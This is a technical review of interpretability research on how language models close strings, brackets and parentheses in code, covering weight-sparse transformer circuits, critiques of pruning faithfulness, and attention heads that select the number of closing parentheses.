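In a language model, DUNE splits the entries of a feed-forward layer's output. Bağcı and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they are not neurons in the sense used here. Each entry is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer, so it is unlikely to respond to only one thing. The better question is whether the neurons themselves need splitting, or whether researchers should study features instead.

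The Arabic feature is a good argument for studying features rather than only neurons. Bricken and colleagues searched the model's 512 neurons for any with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples, and found one neuron with a single such example. The neuron most similar to the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Anyone who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the model had nothing specific to Arabic. The feature also doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, because a second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with it at 0.91. If closing tags are like Arabic, a search for a closing-tag neuron will find only neurons that respond to other things as well.

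But that model had only 512 neurons for all of its text. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, and Arora and colleagues argue that neurons in such models do as well as features. Their evidence, mentioned earlier, is that about 200 neurons can carry subject–verb agreement. They measure this using the difference m between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms:

faithfulness = (m with only the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with all − m with none)

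"With none" means that every neuron is held at its average activation. If m is 5 in the full model, 1 with no neurons and 4.8 with only the chosen ones, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. A second test does the reverse, holding the chosen neurons at their averages and leaving the others alone. If the chosen neurons account for nearly all of the difference, m should then fall almost to 1.

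The result depends on how the neurons are chosen. Arora and colleagues needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features when they used an older method for estimating each neuron's importance. The difference disappeared with a newer method, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the model with linear approximations when it traces effects backwards. They add that an autoencoder has reconstruction error and may also split one concept across several features.

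Their work also shows both the value and the limits of automated labels. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method picked out 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They selected 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer in the way the labels suggested. For instance, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, labelled for the concept of a state, did not change the top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

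The two sides are partly answering different questions. Arora and colleagues ask how few units are enough to produce one behaviour, while Bricken and colleagues ask whether a unit responds to only one thing across all text. They can both be right, because 200 neurons may be enough for a task even if each also responds to several unrelated things. Calling a unit a "closing tag neuron" implies that it responds only to closing tags, so finding a small circuit for closing tags would not be enough to justify the label. That would also require counting how often each neuron in the circuit is active on text without tags.

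## How does a model trained with few connections close strings and count brackets?

Unlike the transformers described so far, the small ones that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* were meant to be readable. The researchers forced almost all of the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons and makes it practical to follow the connections by hand. They did so for two tasks, closing quoted strings and closing nested lists, and for both they can name the units involved and explain the computation.

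### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers. They were trained on Python code written by two of OpenAI's larger models, with 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary code. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls over the first half of training, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also contain a full table of which token tends to follow which, so the few remaining weights don't have to store common pairs.

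Sparsity also makes single coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, worth studying as units. Rotating the axes would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so a sparse model, unlike an ordinary one, depends on its particular axes. In Gao and colleagues' circuits, a node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

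The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quote, and in another it has to close a list with `]` or `]]`. Others involve telling lists from dictionaries or indenting the line after a `for`, but none of the 20 involves tags.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do it. They gave every node a switch that, when off, froze the node's activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusted the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted its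 training data equally well. When the researchers ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model alone, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

The search leaves some unnecessary nodes behind. The researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each, removing these nodes by hand and checking what the remaining ones do.

### Closing a string

The string circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this model's tokenizer, `("` and `('` are single tokens, and so are the matching `")` and `')`. The embeddings of the two opening tokens write to two residual channels. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read these channels, and both write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is a quote detector, positive on either kind of opening quote. Channel 460 indicates the type of quote, with positive values for double quotes and negative values for single quotes.

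Getting from the first pair of channels to the second takes only a sum and a difference. In a simplified version, neuron D is 1 on `("`, neuron S is 1 on `('`, and both are otherwise 0:

| Token | D | S | Quote detector (D + S) | Quote type (D − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in layer 10 then carries the type to the end of the string. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query from the current token by a key from the earlier one. It converts the scores into shares of attention by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. In this circuit, the query is a constant and the key comes from the quote detector. Suppose the opening quote scores 8 and 20 other tokens score 0. The quote's share is then

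e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20) = 0.993

so the head copies almost the full +1 or −1. It writes the result to channel 83, which favours `")` when positive and `')` when negative. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the model fails the task if these few edges are deleted.

To check whether the query is really constant, the researchers also fixed it at one value across all the training data, which raised the average loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss, but not all of it.

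Channel 83, a good example of a state unit, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere across the training data. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example for its clarity and that not every node is so clean. The quote cell in the 2015 LSTM stored its value, but here the head attends to the opening quote again at every position.

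The nine edges alone can't explain how the model closes strings so reliably. Suppose a file contains `print('a')` and then `print("b`. The two opening quotes have the same key, so each gets about half of the attention, and their types, −1 and +1, cancel out. Closed strings cause a similar problem. The opening quote is still in the text, so with only these edges the head would keep attending to it and signalling an open string. Some other part of the model must handle these cases. It could be a key that grows over the course of the text and so favours recent tokens, which the researchers report seeing in some of their circuits. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and two attention channels, so the missing part could be among the other 32.

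### Counting brackets by averaging

The bracket circuit has to choose between `]` for a flat list and `]]` for a nested one. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, which a head in layer 2 combines into a single open-bracket signal. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends about equally to all the tokens so far. It therefore averages the open-bracket signal over those tokens and writes the result to channel 1249, which the researchers interpret as nesting depth.

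A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no signal. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens' scores. Channel 1249 supplies the query, so a higher average raises the tokens' scores. The head writes almost nothing until they exceed the sink, and then it writes to channel 1079, which makes `]]` a more likely prediction.

A small version with invented constants shows how this can go wrong:

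average = number of `[` tokens / number of all tokens

output = 1 / (1 + e^(14 − 200 × average))

The output reaches one half at an average of 0.07. Above that, the model predicts `]]`.

| Text | `[` tokens | All tokens | Average | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.02 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 1.00 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 26 | 0.077 | 0.80 | `]]`, wrong |
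| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.02 | `]`, wrong |

In the third row, the comment adds six tokens, including an opening bracket that is never closed. The circuit cannot distinguish this bracket from one inside the list. In the last row, the nested list has as many brackets as before, but the additional numbers lower the average to that of a flat list.

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then found them in the model. For the first, they used this prompt:

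```
# Don't get distracted: [
values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12
```

The model closed the flat list with `]]`. The second test used the complete, unpruned model and nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, channel 1249 weakened and the probability of `]]` fell, until the wrong answer became more likely. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but long lists could also make other mechanisms fail, so this is only weak evidence that they share the circuit.

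The invented version would also get flat lists of fewer than 15 tokens wrong, because a single bracket is then enough to pass the threshold. The real model may not have this flaw, because its averaging head can have its own sink, which adds a constant to the denominator and so shrinks the average most in short texts.

Channel 1249 tracks how densely opening brackets occur in the text. It looks like a depth unit on short lists, but its value changes as a list grows. A depth unit would keep its value, as would an LSTM's counter.

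What happens after a bracket closes is less clear. The published account describes nothing that subtracts for `]`, so an earlier list that has closed should also raise the average. But the researchers tested brackets that never closed, and they mention a node in this circuit with separate levels for being outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. That node would need some information about closing brackets. A test with several complete lists before the open one would show whether the model has this information.

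The bracket circuit also needed more simplification than the string circuit. The published version leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. Layer 3 appears mainly to amplify what layer 2 has written to channel 1249. When the researchers replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's, the model's loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed it. They therefore dropped layer 3 and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide units that have several functions, though they think it is harmless here. The six remaining channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without starting from a task.

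A third circuit is closer to what a model would need to close a tag. After `current = set()`, the model has to follow a later use of `current` with `.add` rather than the `+=` that would suit a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the `set()` token. Later, another head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type. For a closing tag, which token the model has to find would also depend on which elements are still open.

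### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to train a large one just to interpret it. Gao and colleagues instead tried to use a small sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention and feed-forward layer, that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded both accurate translation and predictions that stayed close to the dense model's when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

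A bridge makes it possible to choose one channel in the sparse model and steer the dense one:

change in the dense model = strength × (target activation − current activation) × bridge vector

The bridge vector is the direction in the dense model that corresponds to the sparse channel. The target activation comes from a matching prompt with the other answer, and the strength ranges from 0 to 1.

The researchers tried this on a dense model with four layers. They first chose a sparse channel for quote type and gave the models a string that opened with a double quote. When they moved the channel towards its value for a single quote, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The second channel they chose was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, which must end in a colon. They moved this channel towards its value for `while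 True` on code ending in `return True`. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon instead of a newline, but the effect was weaker than for quotes.

These results show that the dense model has directions that influence the closing quote and the colon. They don't show that it has a single neuron or channel for either, since a bridge vector can change many coordinates of the dense model at once. They also don't show that the dense model computes the quote type the same way the sparse model does. The bridges were trained to make the two models' activations interchangeable, so this sparse model has more in common with the dense model than a separately trained one would.

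Comparing circuits directly is also difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and sparse models trained to choose the next step of a proof in the language Lean. The dense and sparse circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Their top ten attention heads overlapped heavily, but much of this overlap came from a fixed rule for choosing among heads with equal scores, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

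A newer method avoids training a sparse model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices. Each dimension between the two matrices is a unit with few connections, which researchers can ablate like any other. On GPT-2 and several Qwen models, including one with 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from competing methods. Yan, Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to closing quotes or counting list brackets.

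### Did pruning find the model's own circuits?

Pruning searches an enormous number of combinations for one that does the task, so it could find one that works even if the full model does the task differently. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, notes that similar searches have found working subsets in vision networks with random weights. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and, like Gao and colleagues, found that they mostly had smaller circuits than a dense model. But several of these circuits did not match what the full model was doing.

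Drori pruned a model on a nonsense task. The model had to predict "when" after a clause about a woman, such as "when rita went to the woods", and "is" after a clause about a man. It had no reason to have learned this before pruning, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore not enough to show that the model has a mechanism for the task.

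Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. A head that attended mainly to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the pruned one, because pruning had removed all its queries and keys. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

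Drori also showed how a circuit can fail outside the data used for pruning. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every pruning example, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of such sentences, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the second rule, which always fails when the genders are the same.

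Pruning can find a circuit that does the task differently from the full model, partly because the model rescales the residual stream just before it computes the scores. With most nodes gone, the stream is smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. When Drori kept the scale from the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling can't be the whole problem.

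Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which is little evidence for or against sparse training itself. Drori's setup also differed from that of Gao and colleagues. Drori studied English, used only two layers, and set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful but much larger.

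The nonsense task mainly casts doubt on the 16-fold difference in size, which comes from the same kind of search across 20 tasks. The researchers traced only three circuits by hand. The reverse ablations help, because removing nodes that the model never used for a task should not hurt its performance on that task. But a node can matter for a task without playing the same role as in the pruned circuit. Circuits from sparse models also don't always pass this test. Yan and colleagues trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small and found circuits for four tasks. For two of them, including one on Python docstrings, removing the circuit did almost no harm or even improved performance. But their model kept about a third of its weights, far more than the sparsest models here, and they chose nodes by a different method.

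Channel 83 distinguishes the two kinds of string across the training data, so its role in the string circuit isn't an artefact of the pruning task. The best evidence that the same is true of the bracket circuit is the pair of predicted errors. The prompts that test for these errors weren't part of the ordinary task, and the researchers found the long-list error in the full model. If the averaging were an artefact of pruning, there would be little reason for channel 1249's activation and the probability of the correct answer to fall together as the list grows.

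Drori's criticism applies most strongly to the even attention in layer 2 of the bracket circuit, since pruning can produce even attention by removing queries and keys. The errors support some kind of averaging over the text, but a head that gave somewhat more weight to recent tokens could also produce them. Measuring the head's attention in the full model, on both short and long lists, would test more directly whether it is even.

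Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard for this kind of claim, which is that replacing an irrelevant node's activation with its value from any other text shouldn't hurt performance. In their early experiments, this standard was much harder to meet than one that replaces the activation with an average. A reader's comment on Drori's post suggests a different test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running. A circuit that works only because the removed nodes happen to cancel out should fail this test.

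### Reading single weights across ordinary code

A weight may do something different in other code than it does in the string circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many single weights have one short description that holds across text like a model's training data. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a rule for where the weight should matter.

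To score a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't:

recovery = share of the lost performance that returns in the first case

inverse = share that returns in the second case

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 and rises to 2.3410 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A rule needed a score of at least 0.75 and could apply to at most half of all positions. Under that limit, a rule that picked positions at random would score about 0.5 at best.

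The researchers then tested each weight's best rule on new text. The last column of this table counts only weights whose rule reliably passed across ten further samples:

| Model | Text | Passed on one new sample | Reliably passed on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
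| Pythia-70M (dense) | The Pile | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the feed-forward layers. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the first column of results. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The study includes no dense version of the Python model, so its higher percentage than Pythia's could partly come from being trained on Python rather than the Pile.

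Even in the Python model, most nonzero weights did not have a reliable short description. About a quarter of the weights whose removal did the most damage had one. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

The study includes the string circuit's two neurons. Neuron 863 responds to double quotes and neuron 2790 to single quotes. The weights that connect them to the circuit's two input channels scored 0.99 and 0.98. Neuron 863 has three other input weights, and the rules for its inputs cover several settings where double quotes occur, such as dictionary entries and docstrings.

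Another weight in the circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same token can occur inside or outside a string. When rules could also use the eight tokens before it, the best score rose to 0.83. Eight tokens are enough for many short strings, but such a rule cannot detect every case of being inside an open string. A weight that matters throughout a 200-token string could fail the test even if its role were that simple.

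## How do ordinary models choose the number of closing parentheses?

When several function calls end together, as in `print(str(454))`, ordinary models must choose how many closing parentheses to write, much as the sparse model chooses between `]` and `]]`. They usually write them all as a single token. Rai and colleagues searched seven models for attention heads and neurons that push towards the right count. In CodeLlama-7b, they found one head that almost always favours the right token, but no neuron that does so for more than two of the four counts.

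### Four prompts and seven models

The models are the four sizes of GPT-2, plus Pythia-6.9b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-7b. The smallest has 124 million parameters and the largest have about 7 billion. Every prompt consists of a comment, such as `#print the string 454`, and an unfinished line of Python:

| Parentheses to close | Unfinished line | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `print(454` | `)` |
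| 2 | `print(str(454` | `))` |
| 3 | `print(str(str(454` | `)))` |
| 4 | `print(str(str(str(454` | `))))` |

For a given count, only the number changes from prompt to prompt. The researchers drew numbers between 100 and 999 to make 350 prompts per count for finding heads and neurons, 150 for choosing settings and 150 for testing. Without any intervention, the models had these accuracies:

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
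|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-2 XL never closes three parentheses correctly, while GPT-2 Small, with less than a tenth of the parameters, does so about half the time. The many values near 0 and 100 percent probably result in part from the prompt design. All prompts for one count have the same structure, so a model that gives `)))` a slightly higher probability than `))))` on one of them will probably do so on nearly all of them. An accuracy of 0 percent can therefore mean that the correct token was only slightly less probable than the model's choice every time.

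### Scoring one head or neuron at a time

Rai and colleagues scored a head or neuron by applying the logit lens to what it adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which gives its direct contribution to the logit of each of the four candidate tokens. A component is right on a prompt if its contribution to the correct token is at least as large as its contribution to each of the other three. They called a component accurate for a count if it was right on at least 70 percent of the training prompts. To reduce computation, they first dropped every neuron whose output vector has none of the four tokens among its 50 highest-scoring or 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

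In CodeLlama-7b, this left the following numbers of accurate components:

| | Accurate on one count | On two | On three | On four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Neurons | 852 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The other models are similar. None of the seven has a neuron that is accurate for three different parenthesis counts, and only 17 neurons in total are accurate for two.

CodeLlama-7b has 352,256 neurons, 11,008 in each of its 32 layers, rather than the 131,072 the paper reports. The paper's total would mean 4,096 neurons per layer, but the paper also lists a neuron numbered 9,695 in layer 27. The accurate neurons are therefore a smaller share of the model's neurons than the paper's total implies.

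The 852 neurons also need not be tracking how many parentheses a prompt needs. Each count has a single correct answer, so a neuron that always favours `)))` scores 100 percent on the prompts that need three parentheses and zero on the rest. Any neuron whose activation keeps the same sign on all these prompts scores 100 percent on one of the four counts, so accuracy on one count shows only that the neuron favours one number of parentheses over the others. The same could be true of the 27 heads. A neuron that is accurate on two counts must be doing more than favouring one number, because its activation has to change sign with the prompt.

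### Why no neuron gets three counts right

A neuron's activation a only scales its fixed output vector w_out, so its direct push on the four tokens is

a × (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

where p₁ is the product of w_out and the unembedding vector for `)`, p₂ the same for `))`, and so on. These four numbers never change. If a is positive, the token with the largest p gets the strongest push. If a is negative, it is the token with the smallest p. The two tokens in between can never come first, so the neuron is always wrong on two of the four counts, barring exact ties.

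Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama is accurate on one and four parentheses. Its output vector has `)` among its ten lowest-scoring tokens and both `)))` and `))))` among its 50 highest. Its activation averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis and 1.29 on prompts that need four. With invented values of −3, −0.2, 1.8 and 2 for the four p's, it would push like this:

| Activation | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
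|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.04 (prompt needs one) | **3.12** | 0.21 | −1.87 | −2.08 |
| 1.29 (prompt needs four) | −3.87 | −0.26 | 2.32 | **2.58** |

This neuron never ranks `)))` first, even when the prompt needs three parentheses, because a positive activation ranks `))))` first and a negative one ranks `)` first. When it promotes `))))`, it also promotes `)))` almost as much. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion.

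The change of sign shows that the neuron's activation depends on the prompt, and the neuron could be a depth unit. But in these prompts, each open call adds a `str(` to the line, so the neuron could equally well be responding to the length of the line or the number of `str`s. Its behaviour probably doesn't come from extra training on code. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, and neuron 11 in layer 19 of Llama2-7b is already accurate on the same two counts.

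### A head that gets all four right

An attention head adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens, so its output can point in different directions on different prompts and rank the four closing-parenthesis tokens in any order. Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama is right on almost 100 percent of the prompts for every count, while the whole model averages 96 percent. In Llama2-7b, the same head exceeds 70 percent accuracy only for two and three parentheses, so training on code seems to have made it accurate for more counts.

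These prompts contain no closing parentheses, so the head could succeed by counting opening ones. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) had already tested CodeLlama on harder prompts, in which some calls were closed. For example, `print(str(str(str(str(1))` has five opening parentheses and two closing ones, so it needs three more. The 168 prompts used `str`, `list` and `set`, with between 2 and 12 opening parentheses. CodeLlama was right on all the prompts that needed two or four more, but on only 76.2 percent of those that needed three. All the failures had 9 to 11 opening parentheses, while no prompt that needed four had more than eight. The difficulty therefore seems to depend on how many parentheses the model has to track rather than how many it has to write.

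On these prompts, head 0 in layer 30 mostly attended to the innermost call that was still open. Attending to that one token would be enough if earlier layers had already recorded there how many calls enclose it, because the head would only need to retrieve the count. Neither study looked for the parts of the model that would do the counting.

Miller and colleagues found that another head, head 24 in layer 27, also attended to the innermost open call but promoted `))` regardless of how many parentheses were missing. It therefore helped on some prompts and hurt on others, which shows that a head's attention pattern isn't enough to establish that it supplies the count. When two parentheses were missing, `))` typically became the model's leading candidate at layer 25, but when three or four were missing, the right token took the lead only in the last layers.

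### Noisy promotion

The accuracy score compares only the four candidate tokens with each other. It doesn't show whether a component promotes the right token strongly, or whether it also promotes that token on prompts where it is wrong. In a second analysis, Rai and colleagues counted a token as promoted if its score was at least half of the component's highest score for any token in the vocabulary. For each count, they assembled a set of prompts in which half needed that count and half needed one of the others, and calculated:

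recall = share of the prompts needing the token on which the component promotes it

precision = share of the prompts on which the component promotes the token that really need it

If the neuron that always favours `)))` does so strongly enough to count as promotion, it promotes `)))` on all 100 prompts in a set where 50 need it. Its recall is 100 percent, but its precision is 50 percent, no better than chance. Neuron 11 would also lose precision for `)))`, because it promotes that token on prompts that need four closing parentheses.

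Averaged over the four counts, most heads and neurons had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. Head 0 in layer 30 ranks the right token above the other three, but its precision is not high, so it must often promote some of those as well. Rai and colleagues conclude that correct predictions come from many unselective components whose combined effect favours the right token. But a neuron that specialises in one count could also have low averages. If it promoted `)))` exactly when three parentheses are missing and never promoted the other three tokens, it would score zero on the other three counts.

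### Amplifying the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues suspected that the models make errors because unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. To test this, they developed RASteer, a steering method that ranks components by how many of the four parenthesis counts they are accurate on, and then by a score that combines precision and recall. It multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, at every token and for all four counts alike.

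Amplifying ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent for three and four closing parentheses. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100 percent for every number of parentheses, except GPT-2 Small for four. The researchers could not explain this exception. Amplifying neurons was much less effective. For three parentheses in GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads was enough to reach 100 percent, while amplifying 60 neurons had no effect.

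The underlying change may be smaller than a rise from 0 to 100 percent suggests. If later layers don't react to the amplified heads, then

new lead = old lead + (factor − 1) × the heads' contribution to the lead

where the lead is the right token's score minus that of its closest rival. Suppose `))))` trails `)))` by 0.5, and the chosen heads together favour `))))` by 2. A factor of 1.3 gives a new lead of −0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Because the test prompts are so alike, this could correct nearly all of them at once.

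Amplifying the same heads by the same factor left accuracy nearly perfect on the prompts for one and two parentheses. This is more telling, because heads that merely favoured longer runs would tend to cause errors on those prompts. But if the models already scored the correct token far above the longer runs there, a general push towards longer runs might not visibly reduce accuracy. One could check this by adding a constant to the score of `))))` on every prompt, without amplifying any head, and seeing whether this works just as well.

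The researchers also checked whether amplifying 20 heads affected general coding ability, using the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark:

| Model | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

Steering did little harm, but only Llama 2 improved noticeably. It isn't clear whether parentheses had been the obstacle on those nine problems. With up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia declined by 1 to 1.5 percent.

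For comparison, Rai and colleagues also chose heads by activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how much the prediction changed. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either four heads chosen this way or four different heads chosen by RASteer raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100 percent. The model therefore has more than one set of heads that can supply the answer, so ablating a single head might reveal little. In GPT-2 Medium, however, accuracy fell from about 100 to 4 percent when they amplified five patching heads that act on earlier tokens in addition to RASteer's ten. Amplifying a head can therefore reduce accuracy even if the model needs that head for the task.

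### What the direct scores leave out

This scoring misses components that only pass information to later layers, so the study can't identify which units count the open parentheses. Direct scores can also overstate a component's effect, because the next layer may cancel part of it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models.

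This is a bigger problem for neuron 11, which has twelve layers after it, than for head 0 in layer 30, which has only one. But the feed-forward network in layer 30 may partly counteract even that head. When Miller and colleagues tested `str` prompts that needed two parentheses, the layer's attention heads favoured `))` over `)`, while its feed-forward network favoured `)`.

Scoring heads one at a time may also miss computations spread across several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces of attention in their four-layer model typically span several heads.

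Interventions can identify components that act only through later layers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* uses them to establish a five-stage circuit for bracket matching in Pythia-1B. One test removes the part of the activations that carries a particular quantity and compares the damage with the damage from removing random parts of the same size. This circuit determines the type of the next closing bracket, not how many brackets to close.

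### Bracket errors in newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the other three models from 2023. Newer models make fewer syntax errors, though few studies count brackets separately. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that syntax errors fell from 27 percent of attempts with GPT-4 to 1 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, but these figures include type errors. In *CodeEval* (2026), a test of Python skills, syntax errors average 1.8 percent across models, but the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash is 7.3 percent.

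Clojure is a harder case because its expressions often end in long runs of closing parentheses. In the forum thread *#_ as a semantic block-closing marker for LLM-friendly Clojure*, one programmer writes that Claude Opus 4.6 almost never struggles with them. Another says that models usually get the indentation right, and recommends a tool that uses it to correct the parentheses. These are anecdotes, but if the second programmer is right, models may choose indentation without relying on a count of parentheses.

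A recent 7-billion-parameter model can still produce surplus brackets in large numbers. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions that had received further reinforcement learning on code. Each wrote 128 answers to each of 421 problems. The original model's answers were invalid Python in 0.4 percent of cases, against 63 and 67 percent for the other two. In the worse of these, 98.6 percent of the invalid answers had a closing bracket with no matching opening one, or one of the wrong type. One example has three closing parentheses where two are correct:

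```
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

The further training may not have caused the invalid code, because in an earlier run on the same problems, both trained versions produced invalid code less than 1 percent of the time. Fetanat could not establish the cause, which may have been a fault in loading the trained models. Noisy promotion could produce such errors if something weakened the heads that favour the right count, but other kinds of damage could too. Scoring the heads of the original and a damaged version on the same unfinished lines would show whether the heads that normally favour `))` still do so after the damage.

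## Are there neurons for one programming or markup language?

Some units matter for a whole language, such as Go, rather than for one kind of bracket or tag. Removing a few hundred of them can leave a model almost unable to write working Go while barely affecting its Python. Researchers have had less success isolating units for HTML. Even a unit that matters only for Go may not track how Go code nests, because languages also differ in keywords, comment marks and spacing.

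### Early examples

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that read only a few neurons, or just one, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To find neurons that identify a programming language, they took source files in nine languages, including HTML and XML, averaged each neuron's activation over part of each file, and looked for the neurons whose averages best predicted the language. Averages don't show whether a neuron is active throughout Go code or only on certain Go words, so they also recorded activations at every token.

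One neuron in Pythia-1B is active on the word `return` in Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. It must therefore also receive information from earlier in the file, though this could be as simple as the presence of `func` or `:=`, which are common in Go.

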